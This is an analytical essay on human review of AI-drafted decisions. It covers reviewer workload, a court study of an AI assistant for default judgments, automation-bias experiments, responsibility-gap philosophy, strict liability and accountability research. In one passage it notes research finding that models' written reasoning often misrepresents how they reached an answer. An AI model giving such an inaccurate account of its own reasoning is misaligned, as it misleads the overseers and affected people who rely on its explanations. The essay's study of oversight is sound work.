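Here V is the number of outputs in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Reviewing the agency's 9,360 accepted decisions at five minutes each takes 780 hours a month, or about five people working full time. Five minutes is a low estimate, since human review in Nevada can take 10 to 30 minutes.

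The number of errors that nobody detects is

Vp(1 − d)

where p is now the share of wrong decisions among those that reach the approver. At the agency, this gives the 30 errors calculated above.

If the volume doubled to 18,720 decisions while the staff stayed the same, the work would take 1,560 hours, but only 780 would be available. If approvers gave half the decisions the full five minutes and signed the rest unread, they would correct about 20 of the 100 wrong ones, and the detection rate across the whole batch would fall to 20%. The number of wrong decisions that take effect would rise from 30 to 80 a month, but a director who followed only the number of corrections, Vpd, would see no change, because it would still be 20 a month.

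The approvers could instead spend two and a half minutes on every file. This would be better if they found most errors in the first few minutes. If d fell only to 30%, for example, 70 wrong decisions would remain. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on such time pressure at patent offices. Examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

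Hiring more approvers works only for a while. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once delays the shortage by 2.6 years. The paper applies this argument to fields where anybody can submit material, such as patents and court filings, and presents the condition it depends on as a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated. According to the paper, hospitals are unlikely to have the same problem, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses. A benefits agency is probably in between, because the number of people who lose their jobs limits the number of claims, but AI makes appeals easier to write.

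More accurate drafts do not necessarily take less time to review, because a reviewer has to read all of a ten-page ruling whether or not it contains a mistake. When reviewers do speed up, it is largely because they skip checks.

### A study where assistance helped

The best evidence that people can review well with AI comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who never responded, if the creditor's papers meet legal requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year. They spend about four minutes on each request, and the files average 55 pages.

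Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined the court's performance without AI. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a debt that was too old to collect.

They then built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement, with quotations and tables from the creditor's papers. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without, with up to ten minutes per case. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time.

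The improvement was largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. They made 47% fewer errors on the date of the last payment, 48% fewer on the debtor's address and 62% fewer on the debt's balance when the original lender wrote it off. They were also 30% to 34% faster on these three requirements.

Accuracy reflects both missed defects and false alarms, so the table shows it separately from the share of defects that students found, which corresponds to d. The table covers the five requirements on which the cases had defects.

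| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Defects found without AI | Defects found with AI | Reviews with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 91% | 97% | 32 |
| Balance at write-off | 86% | 95% | 79% | 86% | 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 68% | 63% | 19 |
| Amount matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 61% | 94% | 18 |
| Record of who owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 50% | 50% | 6 |

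On the three requirements with the large improvements, students found roughly as many defects as before. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which also matter because wrongly rejecting a valid case delays it and wastes staff time. Detection of defects in the amount rose from 61% to 94%, the only large improvement in detection, but Worledge and colleagues caution that this reflects only one or two cases. The assistant did not obviously make the students less vigilant. They sometimes followed its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

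The comparison with the court may matter more than the one between the two groups of students. Even without AI, students rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects, while the court had rejected none of the six such cases in its sample. The students had a written checklist and up to ten minutes per case, compared with about four at the court. Six cases are too few for a precise comparison, but a court that wants to catch more defects could start by adding the checklist and the extra time.

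Defects were also common, since about a third of the cases in the larger audit contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. This gave the students a reason to stay alert, which the benefits agency's approver lacks. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, whereas automation bias could develop over months. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

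### What makes a reviewer useful

Both the Los Angeles assistant and the dermatology system showed their sources. A student who wants to know when a debtor last paid can open the cited page and read the date, but a physician who reads a cited textbook passage still has to judge whether it applies to the patient. Citations therefore help most when they let reviewers settle the question directly, faster than they could find the answer without help.

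At the benefits agency, whether a source link helps a referee catch an error depends on the type of error. If a draft states that the laid-off cook quit in March, a link to the employer's letter would let the referee see the mistake in seconds. If the draft relies on a repealed rule, a link to the agency's outdated table of rules would make the mistake look correct. The referee could catch it only by checking the current law or already knowing that the rule had changed.

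Omissions are even harder to catch. The people who checked the computer-use agent could compare its claims with screenshots, but they could not see in them a better website that the agent never visited. One participant said it was possible to check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A reviewer with independent knowledge of the case is more useful for finding omissions. The Nevada referee, for example, holds the hearing and listens to the witnesses before the tool drafts the ruling.

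Reviewers also do better when they know where errors are likely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the specific warnings together, so it cannot show which helped. The ratings were an average from three AI models from different developers, so an error that all three share would get a green light.

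*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people make less effort when the AI's prediction is confident, and that the best policy in their setting was to automate those cases and send only the uncertain ones to people.

Suppose a warning signal flagged one fifth of the agency's files, and those files contained 30 of its 50 wrong decisions. Approvers who read only those 1,872 files would have 25 minutes per file instead of five, and one file in 62 would contain a wrong decision instead of one in 187. If the extra time helped them catch 80% of the wrong decisions they read, they would correct 24 a month, four more than before. If they caught less than 67%, they would correct fewer than before. The other 7,488 decisions would take effect unread, including 20 wrong ones.

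## The arguments for one named, answerable person

An approver at the benefits agency who catches 40% of the errors still signs 30 wrong decisions a month without knowing which ones they are. The signature therefore cannot certify that a decision is correct, and human approval may not be the best way to reduce errors. A second automated check in the approver's place might let through only about 16 wrong decisions a month, if its errors overlapped with the first check's about as much as open models' errors overlap with each other.

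The case for an approver must therefore rest on more than detecting errors. In *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) hold that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. They give little explanation for this. At least five arguments could support the claim, but some require a person responsible for each decision, while others require only a person in charge of the system.

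### Accepting the errors that remain

No check or reviewer finds every error, so anyone who puts AI-drafted decisions into effect accepts that some will be wrong. How many errors and which kinds are tolerable depends on how much weight the people harmed by them deserve, and no measurement can settle that. Somebody therefore has to choose, and that person should have the authority to make the choice and a duty to defend it.

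Suppose the agency's check has two settings. The first lets through 50 wrong decisions a month, made up of 40 refusals of people who qualify for money and 10 payments to people who do not. The second lets through 75, made up of 15 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful payments. The second setting lets through more errors, but anyone who thinks that losing a month's rent is much worse than receiving money by mistake will prefer it. A larger audit would not resolve a disagreement about how much worse one error is than the other.

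*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a similar choice in a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. When in doubt, the program reports cancer, so it rarely misses a tumour but gives some healthy people a false diagnosis, which can cause them serious financial and emotional harm. Matthias thinks the programmer chose correctly, and adds that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Many patients would probably agree with the programmer's choice, but it was the programmer, not society, who set the program's threshold for reporting cancer.

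Engineers will often make such choices if the only rule is that a system must be as safe as is technically feasible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) criticises such a rule, proposed by Simpson and Müller, because it makes a moral question look like a technical one. The paper draws a comparison with medical negligence, where courts have been moving away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of reasonable care.

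This argument is sound, but it does not show that every ruling needs a signature, because the agency chooses the setting once and the referee who signs the laid-off cook's refusal has no influence over it. A legislature or board could also choose the setting, and perhaps has a better right to than any single official. The argument does rule out a setting that came with the software and that nobody at the agency can defend.

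### Reasons for the person affected

The cook's complaint is about one decision. A ruling that takes away a person's income needs a justification, and that person is entitled to hear it from someone who understands the reasons and will stand by them. A human has to give the justification because a drafting tool can produce the words but cannot stand by them.

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that when soldiers kill somebody, the grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. If nobody accepts responsibility for the death, Sparrow writes, we treat the enemy "like vermin". This claim is partly about respect, so it would hold even if answering the relatives did nothing to prevent further deaths. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, similarly argues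 that AI systems should be explainable because the people affected may demand reasons, and not only because users need to understand the systems.

A sceptic could fairly reply that the cook does not need a person to get this information. The ruling already states its reasons, and a chatbot could answer follow-up questions at midnight, in the cook's first language, and at more length than a referee with a hundred other files. But a model's account of its own answer may be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning often did not reflect how they reached the answer.

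A referee makes the draft's reasons the agency's own by checking and adopting them, without having to reconstruct what happened inside the model. The cook can then argue with those reasons. If the cook shows that the rule no longer exists, the referee has to give up the reason, and must withdraw the refusal too unless another reason supports it.

This argument supports approval only by a referee who examined the reasons, because one who signed without reading them can only repeat the draft. It also doesn't require anyone to prepare an answer for every claimant in advance. An official who reconsidered cases on request could give a real answer to everyone who asked, with much less work. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter are less likely to ask.

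### Someone whom a sanction can affect

Sparrow considers whether people could punish a machine by docking its wages, restraining it, damaging it or destroying it. In Sparrow's view, none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously enough to feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If wrongdoing should have consequences, a person must bear them when the machine cannot.

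Correcting the machine is no substitute for holding a person accountable. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that reprogramming a violent robot may prevent the next atrocity but leaves no one to answer for the first. They also consider the objection that courts punish companies even though companies, like robots, cannot suffer. They reply that a fine on a company works only because it costs people money.

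However, not every purpose of a sanction requires a person to suffer. The cook needs the missing benefits, which the state is far more likely than a referee to be able to pay. To prevent the next error, the sanction has to affect whoever can change the system, which may be the organisation. Whether the threat of a sanction makes individuals check more carefully is a separate, empirical question.

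Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, separates the moral duty to compensate a victim from being blameworthy. Only condemnation requires a person who did something wrong, and the argument cannot assume that there is one. If a referee read the file carefully and missed a well-hidden mistake, there may be nobody to condemn, even though there is damage to repair.

### When everybody did a small part

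Suppose the legislature repealed the rule in March, but a clerk did not update the agency's table. The drafting tool used the table, the vendor's check confirmed the citation, a manager allowed five minutes per file, and the referee signed. The clerk, the vendor, the manager and the referee can each say somebody else should have caught the mistake. This is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and nobody takes responsibility. The organisation should therefore name one answerable person in advance.

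AI tends to increase the number of people and organizations involved in an outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. A crash may involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. One of them may have acted wrongly and still have a legitimate excuse, because nobody in that position could reasonably have predicted the crash.

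If the agency names the referee, the cook knows whom to ask, and the referee cannot pass the question on. But being named gives the referee no control over the table or the vendor's check. It may also make the others less careful, since they can point to the referee's signature. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, much of the discretion that caseworkers in public agencies once had now lies with software engineers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. This shift makes the problem worse, since the referee may be one of the least influential people in the chain despite being the most visible.

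Kiener (2025) argues that the challenge with AI is an abundance of responsibility, because many agents are responsible for the harm. On this view, the referee's signature does not clear the clerk or the vendor of responsibility. The named person's job would be to find out from the others what happened and give the cook a single account of it. This is useful, but it requires the power to demand information from the vendor and the manager. A referee with five minutes per file lacks both that power and the time to use it.

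### The power to refuse

An automated check can reject only what it was designed or trained to reject. Eventually, a draft will pass every check and still be plainly wrong, so someone needs the authority to refuse it and to stop the system if the error keeps recurring.

The agency may have to give these powers to different people. A referee who notices the repealed rule can refuse one ruling. If the rule affects one claimant in 200, up to 50 drafts a month may rely on it, and a referee who handles a fifth of the files will see about ten of them. Only someone with authority over the whole system can order staff to hold the other 40.

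A referee has to notice that a ruling is bad before refusing it, so this argument depends partly on detection. It still adds a reason to give reviewers the authority to stop a ruling, since finding an error without that authority does not help the cook.

Matthias dismisses the human verifier in a footnote as "the trivial solution", because the cancer program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and a clinic with enough pathologists to check every machine would not need the machines. Sparrow expects human approval of weapons to disappear because air combat may leave less time for a decision than a person needs, enemies can attack the radio link to the human controller, and forces that wait for approval will be at a disadvantage against forces that do not.

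These objections are much weaker for benefit appeals. Nevada already employs referees, and no opponent gains an advantage if a ruling takes another 20 minutes. Delay still matters, because claimants may have no income while they wait.

### The responsibility gap

Even if an agency gives someone a title, a duty to explain and the power to refuse, it may be unfair to hold that person responsible for what the AI system produced. Matthias argues that with some machines it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house with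 a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that continues to learn while in use doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and missing an important meeting. No operator gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to traffic in the building. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer might show that 97% of such lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias says this does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure.

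Matthias calls this problem the responsibility gap. Society can either stop using these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The agency's drafting tool is a less extreme case if its model stays the same between updates. Even so, nobody can predict which of its drafts will be wrong.

Sparrow describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers warned the buyer of the risk and designed the aircraft to make its own choices. Blaming the commander would be unfair because the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who has too much autonomy for a commander to control but too little to be held responsible. Since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each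 death, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Human approval does not necessarily close this gap. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on an AI system to label aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the attack. A referee who relies on an AI system's summary of a long file is in a similar position, but can also read the file itself.

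Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the benefits agency.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Everybody took reasonable care, and the cook still lost |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | The referee cannot say why the draft applied that rule |
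| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to the public | The vendor keeps the tool's workings secret, so the agency cannot describe them to the legislature |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody thinks that updating the table is their job |

An approver with enough time can close the moral accountability gap for a single decision, but signing gives the approver no more control over the draft, so it cannot close the culpability gap. It could even widen the gap in active responsibility if the clerk and the vendor rely on the referee to catch their mistakes.

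Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system, including its staff and procedures, for "meaningful human control". Under one of their conditions, each relevant action of the system must have at least one person who understands the system's abilities and limits, recognises a duty to answer for what it does, and is able to fulfil that duty. This comes close to requiring a named person, but that person may be a designer or a manager and does not have to approve individual outputs.

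### Doubts about the gap

Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps, but thinks that those who believe in them have yet to say when they arise. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks and it injures bystanders, the engineer is clearly to blame for taking so little care, even though they could not control or predict what the vehicle did. A gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. But people who take every reasonable care with an ordinary machine are also blameless when it causes harm, so it is unclear what difference the machine's autonomy makes.

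In the cook's case, if the clerk should have updated the table, the clerk was careless and there is no accountability gap. The hard cases are errors that remain after everybody has worked carefully, and they look much like ordinary accidents. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap that AI creates to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That explanation fits the neglected table well, but it fits unavoidable errors only if the relevant choice was the decision to use the system. Somebody at the agency ought to be able to defend that decision.

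Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale back or halt the use of AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. People have extended it to companies and bureaucracies, which supports his view, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would reply that these have culpability gaps of their own.

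Königs also argues that any gaps that do exist would not matter much. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* even welcomes some of them. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies that a responsibility gap that need not bother anyone makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is largely about words, because Königs had already accepted that a gap could be defined as a problematic absence of responsibility, and would then say that there are no gaps. Neither definition settles whether the cook has lost anything beyond the money and an explanation if nobody is to blame.

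### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens accept much of Sparrow's argument but think he overlooks an option. Before an army uses autonomous robots, a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, could publicly agree to take the blame or praise for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The agreement connects the person to the robots' actions, much as a convention connects a word to its meaning. They compare this responsibility to a ship captain's role-responsibility for what the officers do.

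Champagne and Tonkens argue that a person who is uneasy about signing to accept responsibility for military robots should not deploy them, and that if nobody will sign, nobody should use them. Requiring a signature also encourages scrutiny of the system, because officials who expect to bear the blame have a reason to ask for better evidence before they sign.

An approver such as the referee does something similar on a small scale, accepting responsibility for a ruling before it takes effect and knowing that some rulings are wrong. But a general decides whether to use the robots, can demand more tests, and gets power and prestige in return for accepting responsibility. The referee did not choose the drafting tool, cannot change the time allowed per file, and may lose the job for refusing to sign. Champagne and Tonkens require informed and unforced consent, and say that anyone who coerces a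 person into accepting responsibility is arguably responsible instead. By that standard, a manager who sets an impossible quota should answer for the rulings, at least in part.

Even someone who freely agrees to take the blame may not deserve it. Suppose officials in two states approve the same tool after the same careful tests. A wrongful refusal then leads to an eviction in one state, while nothing serious happens in the other. If consent is enough, only the official whose state had the eviction deserves blame, although both did the same thing. A loan guarantor also agrees in advance to bear the consequences of someone else's actions. If the borrower defaults, the guarantor has to pay, but nobody thinks the guarantor behaved badly.

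Champagne and Tonkens expect an objection like this. They reply that it assumes people can be morally responsible only for acts they caused or have some similar link to, and they see no need to accept that assumption in automated warfare. The reply works for some consequences of an error. An official can promise in advance to explain the error, to see that the victim gets compensation, or to resign, and can fairly be held to that promise. But blame implies that somebody acted badly, and a promise cannot make that true. An official who signed without adequate tests does deserve blame, but for signing recklessly, which would have been just as wrong if no harm had followed.

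*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* makes a similar distinction. It rejects the proposal that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, even after it has happened. An approver's signature can therefore commit them to explaining a ruling and helping to put it right, but punishing them needs a further reason, such as carelessness.

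### Making the organisation pay and naming nobody

The main alternative is to hold the organisation strictly liable and name no individual. The agency would then pay for the harm its wrong decisions cause, whether or not anybody was careless. The cook would have to show only that the refusal was wrong and what loss it caused, not who neglected the table.

Strict liability also puts the pressure on the agency, which can do the most to prevent errors. The agency decides which model to buy, how strict to make the check and how many people to employ, whereas the referee controls little more than how carefully to read. Staff would have less reason to hide mistakes, because admitting one would not make them personally liable. Since the agency would pay regardless of fault, nobody would have to pretend that a careful referee had done something wrong.

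If each wrong decision costs the agency $4,000 in compensation, the 50 that get past the first check cost it $200,000 a month. Approvers who catch 40% of them would save $80,000, and their time is worth about $31,000, so the agency would employ them even if no law required it. A second check that let through only 16 wrong decisions would save $136,000. Approvers with the same detection rate would then catch only about six more errors, saving about $26,000, which is less than their time is worth. An agency that cared only about cost would buy the check and dismiss the approvers. This would be better for claimants than the present arrangement, in which 30 wrong decisions take effect, but not as good as having both.

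The outcome depends heavily on the $4,000. At $5,000 per error, the approvers would save about $32,000 and keep their jobs. Strict liability still requires a value judgement about acceptable errors, because somebody has to decide how much a wrongful refusal should cost the agency. Part of that judgement becomes a price, which a court or a legislature would probably set.

The agency also pays only for errors that somebody discovers and claims for. Claimants who are overpaid are unlikely to report it, and some who are wrongly refused will assume that the agency was right. If only half of those wrongly refused complained, the agency would underestimate the harm to them by half. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability does not deter risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and that rich companies can easily afford to pay. They worry that no-fault schemes will draw attention away from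 preventing harm. Taxpayers fund a public agency's payments, so its director may hardly notice the cost unless the legislature does.

Strict liability does best on two of the five arguments. It gives the victim a better remedy than a named referee could, because the victim gets paid, although it leaves condemnation to some other procedure. It also spares the victim the problem of many hands, because the agency has to pay no matter who made the mistake. The agency still has to work out who should have updated the table, but now has a financial reason to do so.

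Strict liability does not give the cook an explanation. It may even make one harder to get, since an agency that has to pay regardless of fault can settle a claim without explaining what went wrong. It also does not give anyone the power to refuse a ruling or halt the system. An organisation can do either only through people with the authority to act, and liability merely gives it a motive to appoint them.

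An agency could combine the two approaches, as Nevada partly does by having the state pay while the referee explains. A strictly liable agency could also put one official in charge of the acceptable error rate and let that official halt the system. Every claimant would have the right to have another official reconsider the case and explain the result. This would largely satisfy all five arguments without requiring an official to sign every ruling, but no human would look at a case unless the claimant asked.

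## Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

A referee who expects to explain a ruling to the laid-off cook, or to suffer for a mistake in it, may read the draft more closely. Many rules that require a signature rely on this effect, which is separate from the question of whether the cook deserves to have a named person answer for the ruling. Psychologists have tested the effect in simulated cockpits, and accounting researchers have studied what happened when auditors had to start signing in their own names.

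### Answering for the use of an automated aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half of them had an aid that told them when to press a button. At six of the 100 events that needed a response, the aid gave no prompt, and at six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong. On average, those with the aid still missed 2.4 of the six events without a prompt, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid, and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, however, the aid raised the number of correct responses from 84 to 89.

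Nobody in that experiment had to justify anything. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of simulation and varied what students were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds than those who were not accountable. This is the most direct evidence that approvers who must answer for their decisions check the machine better. It gives no reason to expect the same of referees whose manager holds them to a quota, since a quota makes them answerable for speed.

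Shah and Bliss (2017) found a similar effect in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In their study, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable.

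Results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to highly automated cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, telling conscientious referees that they are accountable would add little too.

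Experiments with newer systems are few and small. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a computer game with a software partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) report in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* that accountability increased how much people shared. But sharing is a measure of cooperation, and an approver's job is to find errors. The players who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions than the other players did. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, which is a serious gap for a job people do every day for years.

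An online hiring experiment came closer to the approver's work. Participants chose among applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who first read that they were responsible for the decision did not check the recommendations more thoroughly than the rest, but those who first read that the system could make errors did check more thoroughly. This result does not contradict the cockpit experiment, because reading a sentence about responsibility is much weaker than expecting to face questions, though many approvers get only such a sentence. No published experiment seems to have varied accountability among people who approve the work of a current language model.

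### Thinking harder or playing safe

The mixed results fit a much larger literature. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on many kinds of judgement and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

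Each of these conditions removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can just agree with it, and someone who has already taken a position can look for arguments to defend it. If neither is possible, the best preparation is to work out what a critic might object to. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-wrote the review, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

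In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list experiments with mixed results. In some, accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In others, they clung to failing investments, were distracted by irrelevant details and avoided risk. *Do the Right Thing* tested working professionals instead of students, putting staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

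A referee at a benefits agency may well be in the same position. The agency bought the drafting tool, and the supervisor wants appeals cleared, so the referee has a good idea of which answer will cause the least trouble. If overruling the draft requires a written explanation and signing it doesn't, a referee who fears criticism has more reason to sign. A referee who has already signed 40 rulings that rely on the same repealed rule also has a personal reason not to check whether it is still in force.

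Accountability can also change how many errors people catch without improving their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons, but who demand different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. An analyst who expects punishment only for missed threats will raise it on weaker evidence, and so will miss fewer threats but accuse more innocent countries.

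The same could happen at the agency. If fear of blame made approvers catch 60% of the wrong decisions instead of 40%, they would correct ten more a month, but if they also wrongly changed ten more correct ones, the gain would be cancelled. Counting only the corrections would make this look like a success.

### Answering for the process or for the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. One explanation is that outcome accountability causes more stress, which makes people's thinking rigid, without showing them how to get the right answer.

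Patil and colleagues doubt that this carries over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators preferred, so they had to find an approach they could defend against any objection. Employees usually have a manual, and if they follow it exactly and get a bad result, they can say they did everything required. The way participants were asked to explain themselves may also have helped in the laboratory. Those under process accountability typically expected a face-to-face interview about their reasoning and may have felt respected. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into an accusation.

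The effect of accountability also depends on the type of task. In one reported experiment, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks and better at tasks that required an overall impression. A benefit ruling involves both kinds of task. Checking the date on which the cook lost the job is analytical, while deciding whether a witness is believable is closer to forming an overall impression.

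The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Over ten months the forecasters gave probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The process group had to follow guidelines for good forecasting. The outcome group received the same guidelines but was evaluated only on accuracy.

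Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. However, the forecasters who answered for process shared their knowledge in a way that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The forecasters eventually found out whether North Korea had tested a missile by June, and so who had been right. An approver rarely learns the true answer, and errors are so rare that even an audit is weak evidence about one person. Suppose the agency audits 100 signed decisions from each approver. Someone who catches 40% of the errors leaves about 0.32% of decisions wrong and gets a clean audit 73% of the time. Someone who signs everything unread leaves 0.53% wrong and still gets a clean audit 59% of the time, so rewarding clean audits would mostly reward luck. Planted errors would give a fairer score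 if there were enough of them.

Approvers could easily manipulate reversals on appeal if these were used as a substitute measure. Claimants appeal refusals but hardly ever appeal payments, so an approver could avoid reversals by granting every doubtful claim. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar behaviour at H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers therefore shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services they had not yet received. Earnings rose steadily, but at a cost to the company.

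### Auditors who sign in their own names

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts. Like an approver, the partner signs off on work that others produced and cannot check every item in it. In many countries, audit reports traditionally gave only the firm's name. Several countries then required partners to sign or give their names, which let researchers compare audits before and after the change.

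The British rule applied to financial years that began from April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) examined its first year and found that abnormal accruals fell. These are the part of a company's profit that rests on accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain, and large ones can be a sign of manipulation. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, auditors issued more reports with reservations, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (Liu, 2017) found that British financial analysts also had better information after the rule took effect, partly because of better audits.

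American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit since early 2017, under Rule 3211 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among companies that a rule affects with the change over the same period among companies that it does not. One comparison group had already disclosed its partners' names. Another had released its reports just before the rule took effect and so did not have to name the partners.

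| Study | Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK partners sign the report | Earlier years, matched US companies and other European ones | Better audits on several measures, higher fees |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch partners sign the report | Earlier years, and the UK before it had a similar rule | No substantial change |
| Burke and colleagues | US firms name the partner in a filing | Earlier years | Better and faster audits, higher fees |
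| Cunningham and colleagues | US firms name the partner in a filing | Earlier years and US companies outside the rule | No significant change that the rule explains |

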